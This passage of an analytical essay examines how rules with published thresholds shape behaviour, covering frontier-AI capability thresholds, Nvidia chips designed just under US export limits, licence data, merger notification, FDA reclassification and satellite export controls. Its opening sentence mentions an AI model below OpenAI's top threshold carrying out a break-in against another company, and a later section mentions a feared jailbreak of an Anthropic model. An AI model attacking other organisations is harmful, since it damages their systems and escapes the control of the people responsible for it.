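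Astra, the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, was not involved in the break-in, so the model that carried it out was below the top threshold. A model can therefore be correctly found not to have reached "Critical" and still attack another company.

### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

OpenAI did not report crossing a similar threshold for AI self-improvement when it announced Astra. Under its 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" level if its effect, compared with a 2024 baseline, is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical" requires either a superhuman AI researcher or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company could double its pace, as METR thinks Anthropic probably has, and still be far below the speed required for "Critical".

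In its system cards from late 2025, OpenAI judged self-improvement largely through tests. In some, a model had to reproduce code changes that OpenAI staff had made. Another used 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. While models fail such tests, the results can support a decision that the threshold was not reached, but OpenAI will need other evidence once models pass, as Anthropic did.

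In August 2025 METR, an outside evaluator, examined whether GPT-5 could greatly accelerate AI research and judged this unlikely. OpenAI promised that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra, but its announcements are mostly about hacking and misbehaviour. A study of OpenAI's overall rate of progress, like the one METR did at Anthropic, would be more useful for this threshold than another test of a single model.

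### A delay that no threshold required

Companies can also hold back without using a gate. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model acts as intended). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research would continue, and as an experiment the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

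A count of reviews or threshold crossings would not include this delay, although it held up a larger project than most of the safeguards described above did. It came 20 days after Anthropic said it had met its AI research threshold, so that determination may have influenced the delay even though no rule required one. Internal records from November could show whether it did.

The six-week delay may also have been less of a sacrifice than it sounds. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project (2026), estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks. Much of the time is not lost because researchers who keep working on a smaller scale can prepare improvements for January. However, the estimate covers only the postponement, and the security and alignment work done during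 the delay could be more valuable.

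## Products built to sit just below a limit: export controls on chips

Export limits on chips are published numbers, so anyone with a chip's specifications can work out how far below the limit it sits. Researchers can therefore look for bunching, where many products sit just under the limit and few just above it. AI companies judge for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold, and outsiders can rarely tell how close a model came to it.

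### Measuring a cluster

*Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews the method, which economists developed to study taxes and then applied to many other rules as administrative records became easier to obtain. A researcher groups cases by the number the rule uses and fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out a band around the limit. Extending the curve across that band estimates how many cases would have been there without the rule.

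Suppose a rule requires a review of any drone that can carry 100 kg or more. The figures below are invented.

| Payload | Expected without the rule | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to under 95 kg | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 95 to under 100 kg | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| 100 to under 105 kg | 20 | 2 | −18 |
| 105 to under 110 kg | 20 | 8 | −12 |
| 110 to under 115 kg | 20 | 20 | 0 |

There are 30 more drones than expected just below the limit and 30 fewer just above it. The expected number just below the limit was 20, so the rule added 1.5 times as many drones as would normally be there. Because the excess and the shortfall match, the makers probably modified 30 drones to bring them under the limit. If the excess had been only 12, something else must have happened to the other 18, perhaps cancellation or a move to a factory abroad.

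Hardly anyone builds a drone that carries 101 kg, because the one extra kilogram would require the whole review. The resulting gap above the limit closes at 110 kg, which suggests that few makers would give up more than about 10 kg of payload to avoid the review. If the burden rose only gradually above the limit, there would be no such gap, and the cluster alone could not show how strongly makers had responded.

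The method assumes the limit affects only cases near it. That assumption fails if a maker trims a drone this year and bases next year's on the trimmed design, because the rule then also changes the counts further from the limit. People also like round numbers, and some drones might carry 99 kg for reasons unrelated to the law. Checking whether the cluster existed before the rule helps with both problems.

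If products start to cluster just below a limit when the rule takes effect, and a gap opens just above it, that is strong evidence that makers responded to the rule, as companies do when they price mergers just below the size they must report. The cluster does not show whether the hazard changed. Cutting a drone's payload from 101 kg to 99 kg leaves it about as dangerous as before, while cutting it from 109 kg to 99 kg reduces the payload by nearly a tenth. If the danger lies in the drone's targeting software, cutting the payload may barely reduce it.

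### Four chips and a limit of 4,800

The main US limit for AI chips is based on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, which gives the same result.

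The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. A month later, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same computing power as the A100 but a link speed of 400 GB/s. It later modified its next chip, the H100, in the same way to make the H800.

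The table uses Nvidia's published specifications, for the server-module versions of the data-centre chips and the 80 GB version of the A100.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
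| RTX 4090 | 330.3 × 16 = 5,285 | none | 1,008 |
| RTX 4090D | 294.2 × 16 = 4,707 | none | 1,008 |

In October 2023 the bureau removed link speed from the test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called this "the same parameter around which Nvidia had designed its China-specific chips". The A800 and H800 now needed licences because of their computing power alone. The bureau also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This was to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of one restricted chip, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*.

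Nvidia then designed the H20. According to Export Compliance Daily, the rule's lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20's TPP is 2,368, about 1% below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is about 2.9, just below the 3.2 threshold. Its link speed is back up to 900 GB/s.

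The changes in link speed are the best evidence that Nvidia designed its chips to fit the rule. Nvidia reduced the speed while the rule took it into account and restored it once the rule no longer did. Engineering or demand can't easily explain this, since Chinese customers presumably wanted fast links throughout. There are too few chips for the statistical method, but comparing each chip with the one it replaced tests the same thing more reliably.

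The RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, exceeded the limit of 4,800 by 10%. Nvidia replaced it in China with the 4090D, which has 11% less computing power and is 2% below the limit. Nvidia could instead have notified the government and used the 2023 rule's exception for consumer chips at or above the limit, described in Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). Nine 4090Ds have slightly more total computing power than eight 4090s, so for a buyer who wants to run AI on them, the cut amounts to a modest price rise.

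### Whether the hazard fell

The US government's stated concern is that China could use the chips to train and run AI for military purposes. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results, so slower links between chips leave them idle for longer. The slower links of the A800 and H800 made them somewhat worse for training than the chips they replaced.

The H800 was still good enough for a capable Chinese company to train a powerful model. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, which rivalled leading American models of the time, on 2,048 H800s in under two months, not counting earlier experiments. Its engineers had set aside part of each chip's processing power to manage communication, and had arranged the model so that less data needed to cross the slow links between chips. The restriction still had some effect, because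 that work took time and skill that a less capable team might not have had.

The bureau had reached much the same conclusion more than a year earlier. According to Export Compliance Daily, the bureau said in October 2023 that it needed the wider limits to cover chips that fell below the old ones but were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". A regulator issuing a stricter rule has some interest in describing its old one as too weak, but DeepSeek's report later supported the bureau's case. The new rule could not remove chips that were already in China, though, and by the time the report appeared, the chip DeepSeek used to train V3 had needed a licence for over a year.

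The H20 is harder to judge because it has only 15% of the H100's computing power, a much deeper cut than any before it. This greatly reduced the hazard per chip for training, but the H20 can be about a fifth faster than the H100 at running a finished model for one user at a time. To produce each word or part of a word, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and with only one user this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each fills 70 GB. The H20 could read it 57 times a second at 4,000 GB/s, while the H100 could read it 48 times a second at 3,350 GB/s. When many users share a chip, it can do more arithmetic for each reading, and the H20 loses its advantage.

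In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 would need a licence for export to China, as would any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, but did not change the published limits. Three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, it told Nvidia that sales could resume.

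### Compliance, or a limit in the wrong place

Nvidia answers the charge of evasion by saying that it complied with the rule. When it launched the A800, the company said that the chip met the government's clear test and could not be reprogrammed to exceed the limit. In December 2023 Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said that Nvidia was working closely with the government on products that complied. This is a good argument. A numerical limit defines which products the government will tolerate, and if a TPP of 4,707 is too dangerous, the government should have set a lower limit. A company that reduces a product's performance to comply also gives up performance it could have sold.

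Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, rejected this in a speech the same month. She said that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit so that China could still use it for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

The department took 11 months to respond to the A800 and more than a year for the H20, and Nvidia sold the chips lawfully in the meantime. Responding faster would have meant changing the limits every few months, and chip designers, who plan years ahead, could not have kept up. The department could also have relied less on numerical limits and more on officials' judgement, but companies would then have been less sure what they were allowed to sell.

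Nvidia and the department disagreed about whether the limits measured the danger, not about whether Nvidia had designed its chips to fit them. The department has the stronger argument on the A800 and H800, because the cut did not reduce their computing power. For the H20, Nvidia can point to a large reduction in capability, at least for training.

### A limit drawn around two existing chips

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) put the change into effect with a rule published on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, officials now review applications case by case instead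 of starting from a presumption of denial.

AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, less than half a percent below the new limit. AMD launched the chip in 2024, more than a year before the limit existed, and the rule names both the MI325X and the H200 as examples of chips that qualify, so the bureau evidently chose a limit that these chips would meet. A limit has to come before a product for a narrow margin to be evidence that the designer was responding to it.

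EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the rule's other conditions: the exports must not reduce the supply available to American customers, Chinese buyers must have compliance and screening procedures, and the chips must be independently tested in the United States.

### What the licence figures leave out

The bureau normally keeps licence applications confidential, but it must show them to the leaders of the responsible congressional committees on request, according to the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*. On 19 November 2026 the House committee published a set of them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the history of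 the export control law. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies, and the bureau had approved 879,868 of them, or 26%.

Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. Analysts drew opposite conclusions from them, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Stacy Rasgon of the research firm Bernstein thought that approving about one chip in four showed that the process was working. Chris McGuire, a former US official, found it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and doubted that the department had seriously reviewed the applications. The Pentagon added some of those companies to the list only after the bureau had approved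 their licences.

A low approval rate is weak evidence of careful review, because applicants can ask for more than they expect to get. The committee's totals also don't separate refusals from applications that were pending or that the bureau had returned without a decision. The bureau returns some applications because they are incomplete and others because the product needs no licence, so returns can't all be counted as refusals.

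The quantities also suggest that officials may not have weighed each buyer's needs and risks separately. Of the nine approvals that EconoTimes lists, seven are for exactly 75,000 chips, though the buyers range from Alibaba to the ride-hailing company DiDi. Either the bureau had a ceiling for each buyer or the sellers all chose the same round number. ByteDance and Tencent each had approval for 75,000 Nvidia chips in their own names and another 75,000 AMD chips through a wholly owned subsidiary, so any ceiling did not cover a corporate group's combined purchases from both sellers.

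Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion, meaning that the chips would end up with someone else, as "low" in every application. A rating that never varies cannot help officials decide which applications to examine more closely. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said that Nvidia's applications named two firms he suspected of being fronts for smuggling. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. The bureau replies that several agencies take part in its decisions, and Nvidia says the review took more than half a year and came with strict conditions.

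Approval also did not guarantee export. The records, dated 11 May, mark the chips as "Approved, not shipped". AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s. Buyers also needed China's permission to import the chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China allowed the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August. By November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. Its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips remain barred.

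Licence figures leave out sales that need no licence. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in April 2025, and the licence requirement took effect only near the end of that quarter. A researcher who looked only at licences for those months would have seen almost none of Nvidia's AI chip exports to China. The figures also omit smuggled chips and sales for which companies never sought a licence because they expected a refusal.

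### Getting access without a redesign

A company can avoid needing a licence by classifying its chip favourably, without changing the chip itself. Under the 2023 rule, a chip with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800 might need a licence if its maker had "designed or marketed" it for data centres, but not if it was for gamers, so classification depended partly on advertising. Chip factories face a related problem when a customer says its design is below the limits, because they may not know what the finished product will do.

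The bureau has dealt with the factories' problem by requiring them to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless someone shows otherwise in an approved way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a rule in force since 19 November restricted the approved ways of showing this for designers that lack the bureau's approval, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. The Pentagon's directive contains no such presumption. If officials had to treat a weapon as autonomous until its developer proved otherwise, it would be much harder to keep doubtful cases from the reviewers.

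Companies can also buy restricted goods through subsidiaries. The bureau keeps a list of companies that need a licence for many US goods, and for years an unlisted subsidiary could buy goods that its listed parent could not. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Mast welcomed the change in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, Colleagues Commend Trump Administration's Closure of BIS Loophole*, saying that blacklisted companies could no longer use subsidiaries to get around the controls. Six weeks later the department suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

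Renting computing power abroad is perhaps the easiest way around the restrictions, because the chips never enter China. The 2023 rule already covered chips for foreign data centres owned by Chinese companies, but a Chinese company could still rent computing power from somebody else's data centre in, say, Malaysia. Counts of chip exports to China would not have included these rentals. On 15 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to stop companies from using such arrangements to get around the existing restrictions (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

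According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide companies based in China, or in certain other countries, with a combined TPP of more than 12 million. That is equivalent to 758 H200s. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies.

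This limit is also published, so rentals are likely to bunch just below it. A Chinese company could rent 750 H200s from each of four unconnected operators and have 3,000 in total. The bureau partly anticipated this by adding up the computing power of data centres that are linked and run as a unified whole. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to check whether the bureau would count them together, and to consider keeping computers for Chinese customers separate from the rest. That advice is ordinary and lawful, and separation may make the limit easier to check. If researchers could obtain rental contracts, they could look for many just under 12 million and few just above it, a sign that customers were splitting their orders, but there is no public register of these contracts.

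### Controls on AI models

The government has also tried to control the export of AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies were to comply from 15 May, but on 13 May the new administration said it would not enforce the framework.

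The entry for model weights nevertheless stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, so for 18 months a formal requirement existed that nobody applied. An absence of licences under it would not be evidence of either restraint or evasion by companies, because the agency had announced in advance that it would not enforce the requirement. Anyone who counts reviews under a gate should first check that the gate was ever in operation.

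The government then restricted two models anyway. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and Claude Fable 5, a similar model with more safeguards, to a wider public. Three days later the government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order. It covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company switched both models off for everyone to ensure it complied.

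The government has not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic called it an export control directive that cited national security authorities. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) reports that Anthropic understood officials to be worried about a possible jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic objected that the technique had exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find. Outsiders cannot judge who was right without seeing the order or the government's evidence. The Commerce Department ended the restriction on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

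The order did not follow from any published limit. The entry for model weights was dormant and covered the transfer of weights, whereas the order stopped people from using a model that stayed on Anthropic's computers. Someone who had checked both models against every published trigger would have concluded that no restriction applied, and would have been proved wrong within three days of the release. The government had already restricted a chip that met its published limits, in the H20 letter of 2025.

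A rule without a published trigger is harder for companies to design around than a numerical limit like 4,800. But a careful company cannot find out in advance what it must avoid, and officials can act for poor reasons without having to defend them in public. An 18-day suspension of two models, on grounds that remain secret, illustrates both problems.

It may also change how to interpret a later absence of orders. AI developers have now seen the kind of traceable reversal that Friedrich's rule requires. If one of them delays a model or removes an ability from it, fear of another order is a plausible reason. But there is no published threshold for such models to cluster below, so researchers would need internal documents or testimony to learn whether that was the reason.

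## Before-and-after studies of rule changes

A project that nobody started leaves no file or specifications, so it can't appear on a chart of products near a limit. Researchers can still estimate how many projects a review prevented if the rule changes on a known date and people then start more projects of that kind. They also need enough projects to count and a similar group of projects that the change did not affect.

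### Forty-five missing projects

Suppose a government raises the size at which a project needs review. Mid-sized projects become exempt, while large ones need review under both rules.

| Projects started | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly exempt | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| Always covered | 100 | 105 | +5 |

The difference-in-differences method attributes the five extra large projects to whatever else changed that year, such as cheaper loans. Subtracting them from the 50 extra mid-sized projects gives an estimate of 45 projects that the old review was preventing each year. Nobody can tell from this total which 45 of the 150 they are, or whether they are dangerous.

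The method assumes that without the rule change, mid-sized projects would also have grown by five. Researchers can't observe this, so they check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but something else could still have affected only mid-sized projects in the year of the change.

The rule change must also not affect the comparison group. Suppose developers shrink ten large projects to fit under the new limit. Without the change, they would have started 115 large projects and, by the same trend, 115 mid-sized ones. Of the 150 mid-sized projects, ten are shrunken large ones and only 25 are projects that the old rule would have prevented, but the subtraction still gives 45. A cluster of projects just below the new limit would suggest that this had happened.

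### Mergers that nobody had to report

Company mergers provide the clearest real example, though they are not a safety matter. The US government reviews them through a gate with a numerical trigger. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a merger above a certain size to notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission before completing it. Before the Act, companies could rush through a doubtful merger and fight about it afterwards. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, recalls that the government spent 17 years challenging El Paso Natural Gas's purchase of its only potential rival.

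In 2001 the minimum size for merger notification rose abruptly from $15 million to $50 million, and notifications fell by about 70%. Researchers could still count the mergers that no longer needed review, because commercial databases list mergers whether or not the companies notified anyone. Of the four safety gates, only the one for medical devices comes close to allowing this test. The Pentagon publishes no count of possible autonomous weapons, AI companies release few models, and many chip exports need no licence.

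In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared deals whose size fell between the old and new reporting limits with larger deals, which companies had to report throughout. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors rose sharply in this group, and other mergers contributed very little to the overall increase in mergers.

That second comparison helps to explain why companies had been holding back. Notification takes time and incurs lawyers' fees for any deal, but the risk of a challenge from the authorities falls mainly on deals between competitors. If companies had only been avoiding paperwork, bakeries would have bought more trucking firms as well as more bakeries. They seem to have been avoiding scrutiny, although, as Stapp points out, some may have feared a mistaken challenge to a harmless merger.

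The authorities blocked about 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 a year after it, while the study's sample averaged 3,180 mergers a year. Wollmann (2018), in *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”*, explains that companies restructure most challenged mergers instead of abandoning them. Counting only refusals would therefore have missed most of the effect of merger review.

The main objection, which Wollmann acknowledges, is that the study could not show that the extra mergers did any harm. It counted two companies as competitors if they shared a four-digit industry code, and these codes are much broader than real markets. Stapp cites a study of 80 price-fixing indictments. In 52 of them, the coded industry was at least 100 times the size of the affected market. Random errors in classifying companies would normally make the difference between competitors and other companies look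 smaller, not create one. The objection is therefore stronger against claims of harm than against the finding that companies responded to the rule.

Wollmann's later study of kidney dialysis, *How to Get Away with Merger*, measured harm directly. It found that mergers exempt from reporting almost completely escaped enforcement and made care worse, as measured by hospitalisation and death rates. A Microeconomic Insights summary of the same title estimates that requiring reports of every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits at a cost of $10 million. Those figures come from a simulation, and dialysis may be an extreme case because patients need frequent treatment close to home. Research on hospital mergers has found no difference in average price rises between reported and unreported mergers.

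The merger results support the idea that a gate can restrain people who never reach it. A lack of eligible projects cannot explain the missing deals, because companies made those deals once they no longer had to report them. The same mechanism might apply to the Pentagon's senior review, but the size of the effect does not carry over, because the companies, unlike weapons developers, had to fear public investigations and refusals.

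Some companies seem to have arranged their deals to stay under the notification limit. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2019), in *Killer Acquisitions*, studied drug companies that buy a smaller firm to shut down a drug that might compete with their own. Acquired drug projects were less likely to continue if they overlapped with the buyer's products, especially if the buyer faced little competition or its patents had long to run. By a conservative estimate, about 6% of the acquisitions in the sample were made to shut down a competing drug, and a disproportionate number of these fell just below the limit. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes a similar cluster in other deals. Because the limit changes every year, researchers can check whether the cluster moves with it, which would not happen if companies simply preferred round prices.

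This is evidence of project avoidance through redesign, in which companies changed the price or terms of a deal to avoid review. It counts against restraint, because the purchases went ahead and the drugs were still discontinued. Researchers also should not blame a regulator for every abandoned project, since a drug may have failed in trials or its new owner may have wanted to end it. Researchers could not have detected the cluster from only two or three deals a year.

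### Medical devices moved to a lighter class

Review can also stop useful projects. The best evidence of this comes from devices that the FDA moved to a lower risk class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) followed 12 device types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, that moved from Class III, which generally requires premarket approval, to Class II. It also followed a larger group that moved from Class II to Class I, where makers generally only have to register. The table gives yearly averages per device type and the estimated change relative to comparison devices with similar records before the move.

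| Per device type per year | Class III before | Change on moving to II | Class II before | Change on moving to I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.25 | +11.62 | 16.46 | +10.35 (not significant) |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.00 | n/a | n/a |
| Firms submitting their first device of any kind | 0.07 | +0.42 | n/a | n/a |
| Reports of hospitalisation | 0.25 | +2.97 | 0.14 | −1.77 |
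| Reports of death | 0.08 | +0.89 (weak evidence) | 0.21 | −0.43 (weak evidence) |

When devices moved to Class II, submissions of new ones immediately rose from about one a year to four, while patents rose gradually. Rogers suggests that firms already had products on the shelf or on sale in Europe but had not thought American approval worth the cost, so the FDA had no record of them.

The cost of review seems to have mattered more than fear of refusal. Submissions by the firms with the least experience of the FDA rose by roughly 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced. In an industry survey, the average reported cost of meeting FDA requirements was $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device. The survey covered mostly young companies, which had reason to overstate their costs, but a higher cost for Class III devices is to be expected.

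Rogers left out reclassifications that companies had petitioned for. In those cases, patents jumped in the year of the announcement and the long-run increase was more than twice as large, perhaps because companies ask for a lighter rule when they have something ready to sell. AI companies choose when to revise their own policies, so a before-and-after study of their models would have the same bias, and it would probably be worse.

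The study's safety results are less reassuring than its summary, which states that "Severe adverse events do not increase". After the move from Class III to Class II, reports of hospitalisation for each type of device rose from one every four years to about three a year. The increase was about the same size with all three comparison groups, but statistically significant only with the preferred one. ProMarket's *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023), which summarised an earlier version, reported that hospitalisations had increased. Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, described the adverse-event results of an earlier version as mixed in sign and somewhat noisy.

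Patients may have been using more of these devices. If use had risen thirteenfold, the risk to each patient would not have changed. Rogers could match only 3 of the 12 device types to medical procedures in insurance records, too few to work out the risk per use. The estimate for deaths is compatible with no change, but also with an increase of nearly two reported deaths a year for each device type, from about one every 12 years. The finding of "no significant increase" therefore does not show that the lighter route was equally safe.

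The move from Class II to Class I gives the opposite result, an estimated fall of 1.77 hospitalisation reports a year. Reports cannot fall that far from an average of 0.14, so the estimate means that reports rose a good deal for the comparison devices and much less or not at all for the reclassified ones. Rogers puts the reduction at 61% to 71% of the level that would otherwise have occurred. This result depends heavily on the assumption that reports for both groups would have followed the same trend without the reclassification.

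Rogers argues that lawsuits took the place of review. In the period studied, FDA clearance gave makers of many Class II devices some legal protection, which they lost when the devices moved to Class I. Safety improved more at large firms, which have assets worth suing for. It did not improve after a 2015 reclassification of devices that had already lost the protection. Both findings fit the explanation, but they also limit how far the result applies to other fields such as weapons, where soldiers and foreign civilians can rarely sue the maker successfully.

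Rogers's fitted estimates also show that moving a device type from Class III to Class II made the mix of reported events more serious unless the type had been around for about 30 years or more. By then doctors and engineers know how a product fails. No autonomous drone or AI model near a capability threshold has a comparable record.

Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared devices in Europe and the United States and reached a more favourable view of strict review. They found signs that the stricter American tests produced valuable information about the products. In their model, American policy was about as strict as it should be, and Europe would have gained from more testing. Their findings are compatible with Rogers's, because testing provides the most information about new devices and Rogers studied established ones.

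For those established devices, the evidence supports project avoidance and rules out the explanation that nobody had anything to submit. It does not rule out restraint, because the FDA might have rejected some of the new devices under the old rule. It also does not show how many of the lost projects were harmless, though the contact lenses suggest that some were. The FDA took about ten years to announce the lenses' reclassification, which Rogers credits with helping the rise of the ACUVUE brand.

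### The cost of going first

Even a company with a safe product may prefer that another company go through review first. *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk device to the FDA waited 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval than the next one. Such a delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing the device to market. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay. The FDA shortened approval times considerably by publishing guidelines on what it wanted to see.

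Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, which covers an earlier version of the research, reports that after the FDA published guidance on nine kinds of device, later applicants got approval about 40% faster. Firms short of money were 25% to 52% less common among the first entrants than among later ones. This fits the idea that small firms cannot afford to go first, though they may also be less able to afford the invention itself.

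This matters a great deal for a gate that nobody has publicly used, because the next project through it could be the first. The first programme manager to submit an autonomous weapon would have to work out with three senior officials what counts as enough evidence, and the next manager would benefit from that work. Each manager therefore has a reason to wait for another to go first, and the gate could stay unused for years even if the reviewers would have approved several of the weapons.

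Stern's findings support project avoidance and missed referrals as explanations, and make it hard to treat an absence of applications as proof that the reviewers are strict. They contain no evidence about safety. The reasoning applies better than the numbers to a gate with only a handful of cases, because a large weapons programme can absorb a seven-month delay more easily than a small company can.

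### Satellites without American parts

Export controls on satellites show what can happen when the people affected can take their business to another country. In 1996 the US government moved commercial satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's lighter controls. Two American manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, were then accused of helping a Chinese company find out why its rockets had failed. Congress ordered satellites back onto the munitions list, starting in March 1999.

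Under the munitions rules (ITAR), the owner of a foreign satellite with even a trivial American part needed American permission each time they re-exported it. A manufacturer could avoid this by leaving out American parts. In 2002 Alcatel Space, a French company, began advertising "ITAR-free" satellites, which appealed above all to customers who wanted to launch from China. The Space Review reports that Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004.

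Published accounts agree that American manufacturers lost ground but differ on how much and why. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) cites a fall in the US share of satellite manufacturing revenue from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005. Breaking Defense published a much higher estimate, in which the US share of space commerce fell from about 70% to under 30% by 2008 and lost revenue totaled $21 billion over ten years. The Space Review put the losses since 1999 at $2.5 billion to $6 billion.

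Hoffner (2020) argues in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* that the export rules get too much of the blame for the fall in the US share. The share was recovering by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while satellites were still on the munitions list. It fell most steeply during the dot-com crash, when the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt. The crash would have reduced the US share as well as total sales if it hit American manufacturers' usual customers hardest.

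Hoffner's best point is that satellites designed without American parts came too late to explain almost any of the fall to 41%. The first ITAR-free satellite did not fly until April 2005, and the industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the order. Counting orders avoids this delay. Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same* reports that American companies won about 80% of orders for commercial communications satellites in the late 1990s and about 50% in 2000. That drop closely followed the rule change but came two years before Alcatel's advertisements. The rule may have first driven customers to ordinary European satellites and only later encouraged anyone to redesign them.

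The dispute is hard to settle because none of these figures has a comparison group. Researchers could separate customers who wanted a Chinese launch from those who did not, much as Wollmann separated competitors from other companies. If the American share fell equally in both groups, the crash would explain the fall better than the wish to avoid American controls on launches in China.

The survey behind the bureau's report gives more direct evidence of abandoned projects. Of 3,780 organisations, 336 had avoided exporting space products that ITAR covered, and 83 had dropped or changed a line of business because of export controls. One company could not tell from the rules whether its magnets were controlled, so it refused to sell them to a Canadian satellite maker, even though the buyer had said they were not. The survey asked only about harmful effects, and companies that wanted lighter rules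 had a reason to exaggerate them. Even so, the magnet case is a convincing example of a probably harmless sale lost to confusion about the rules.

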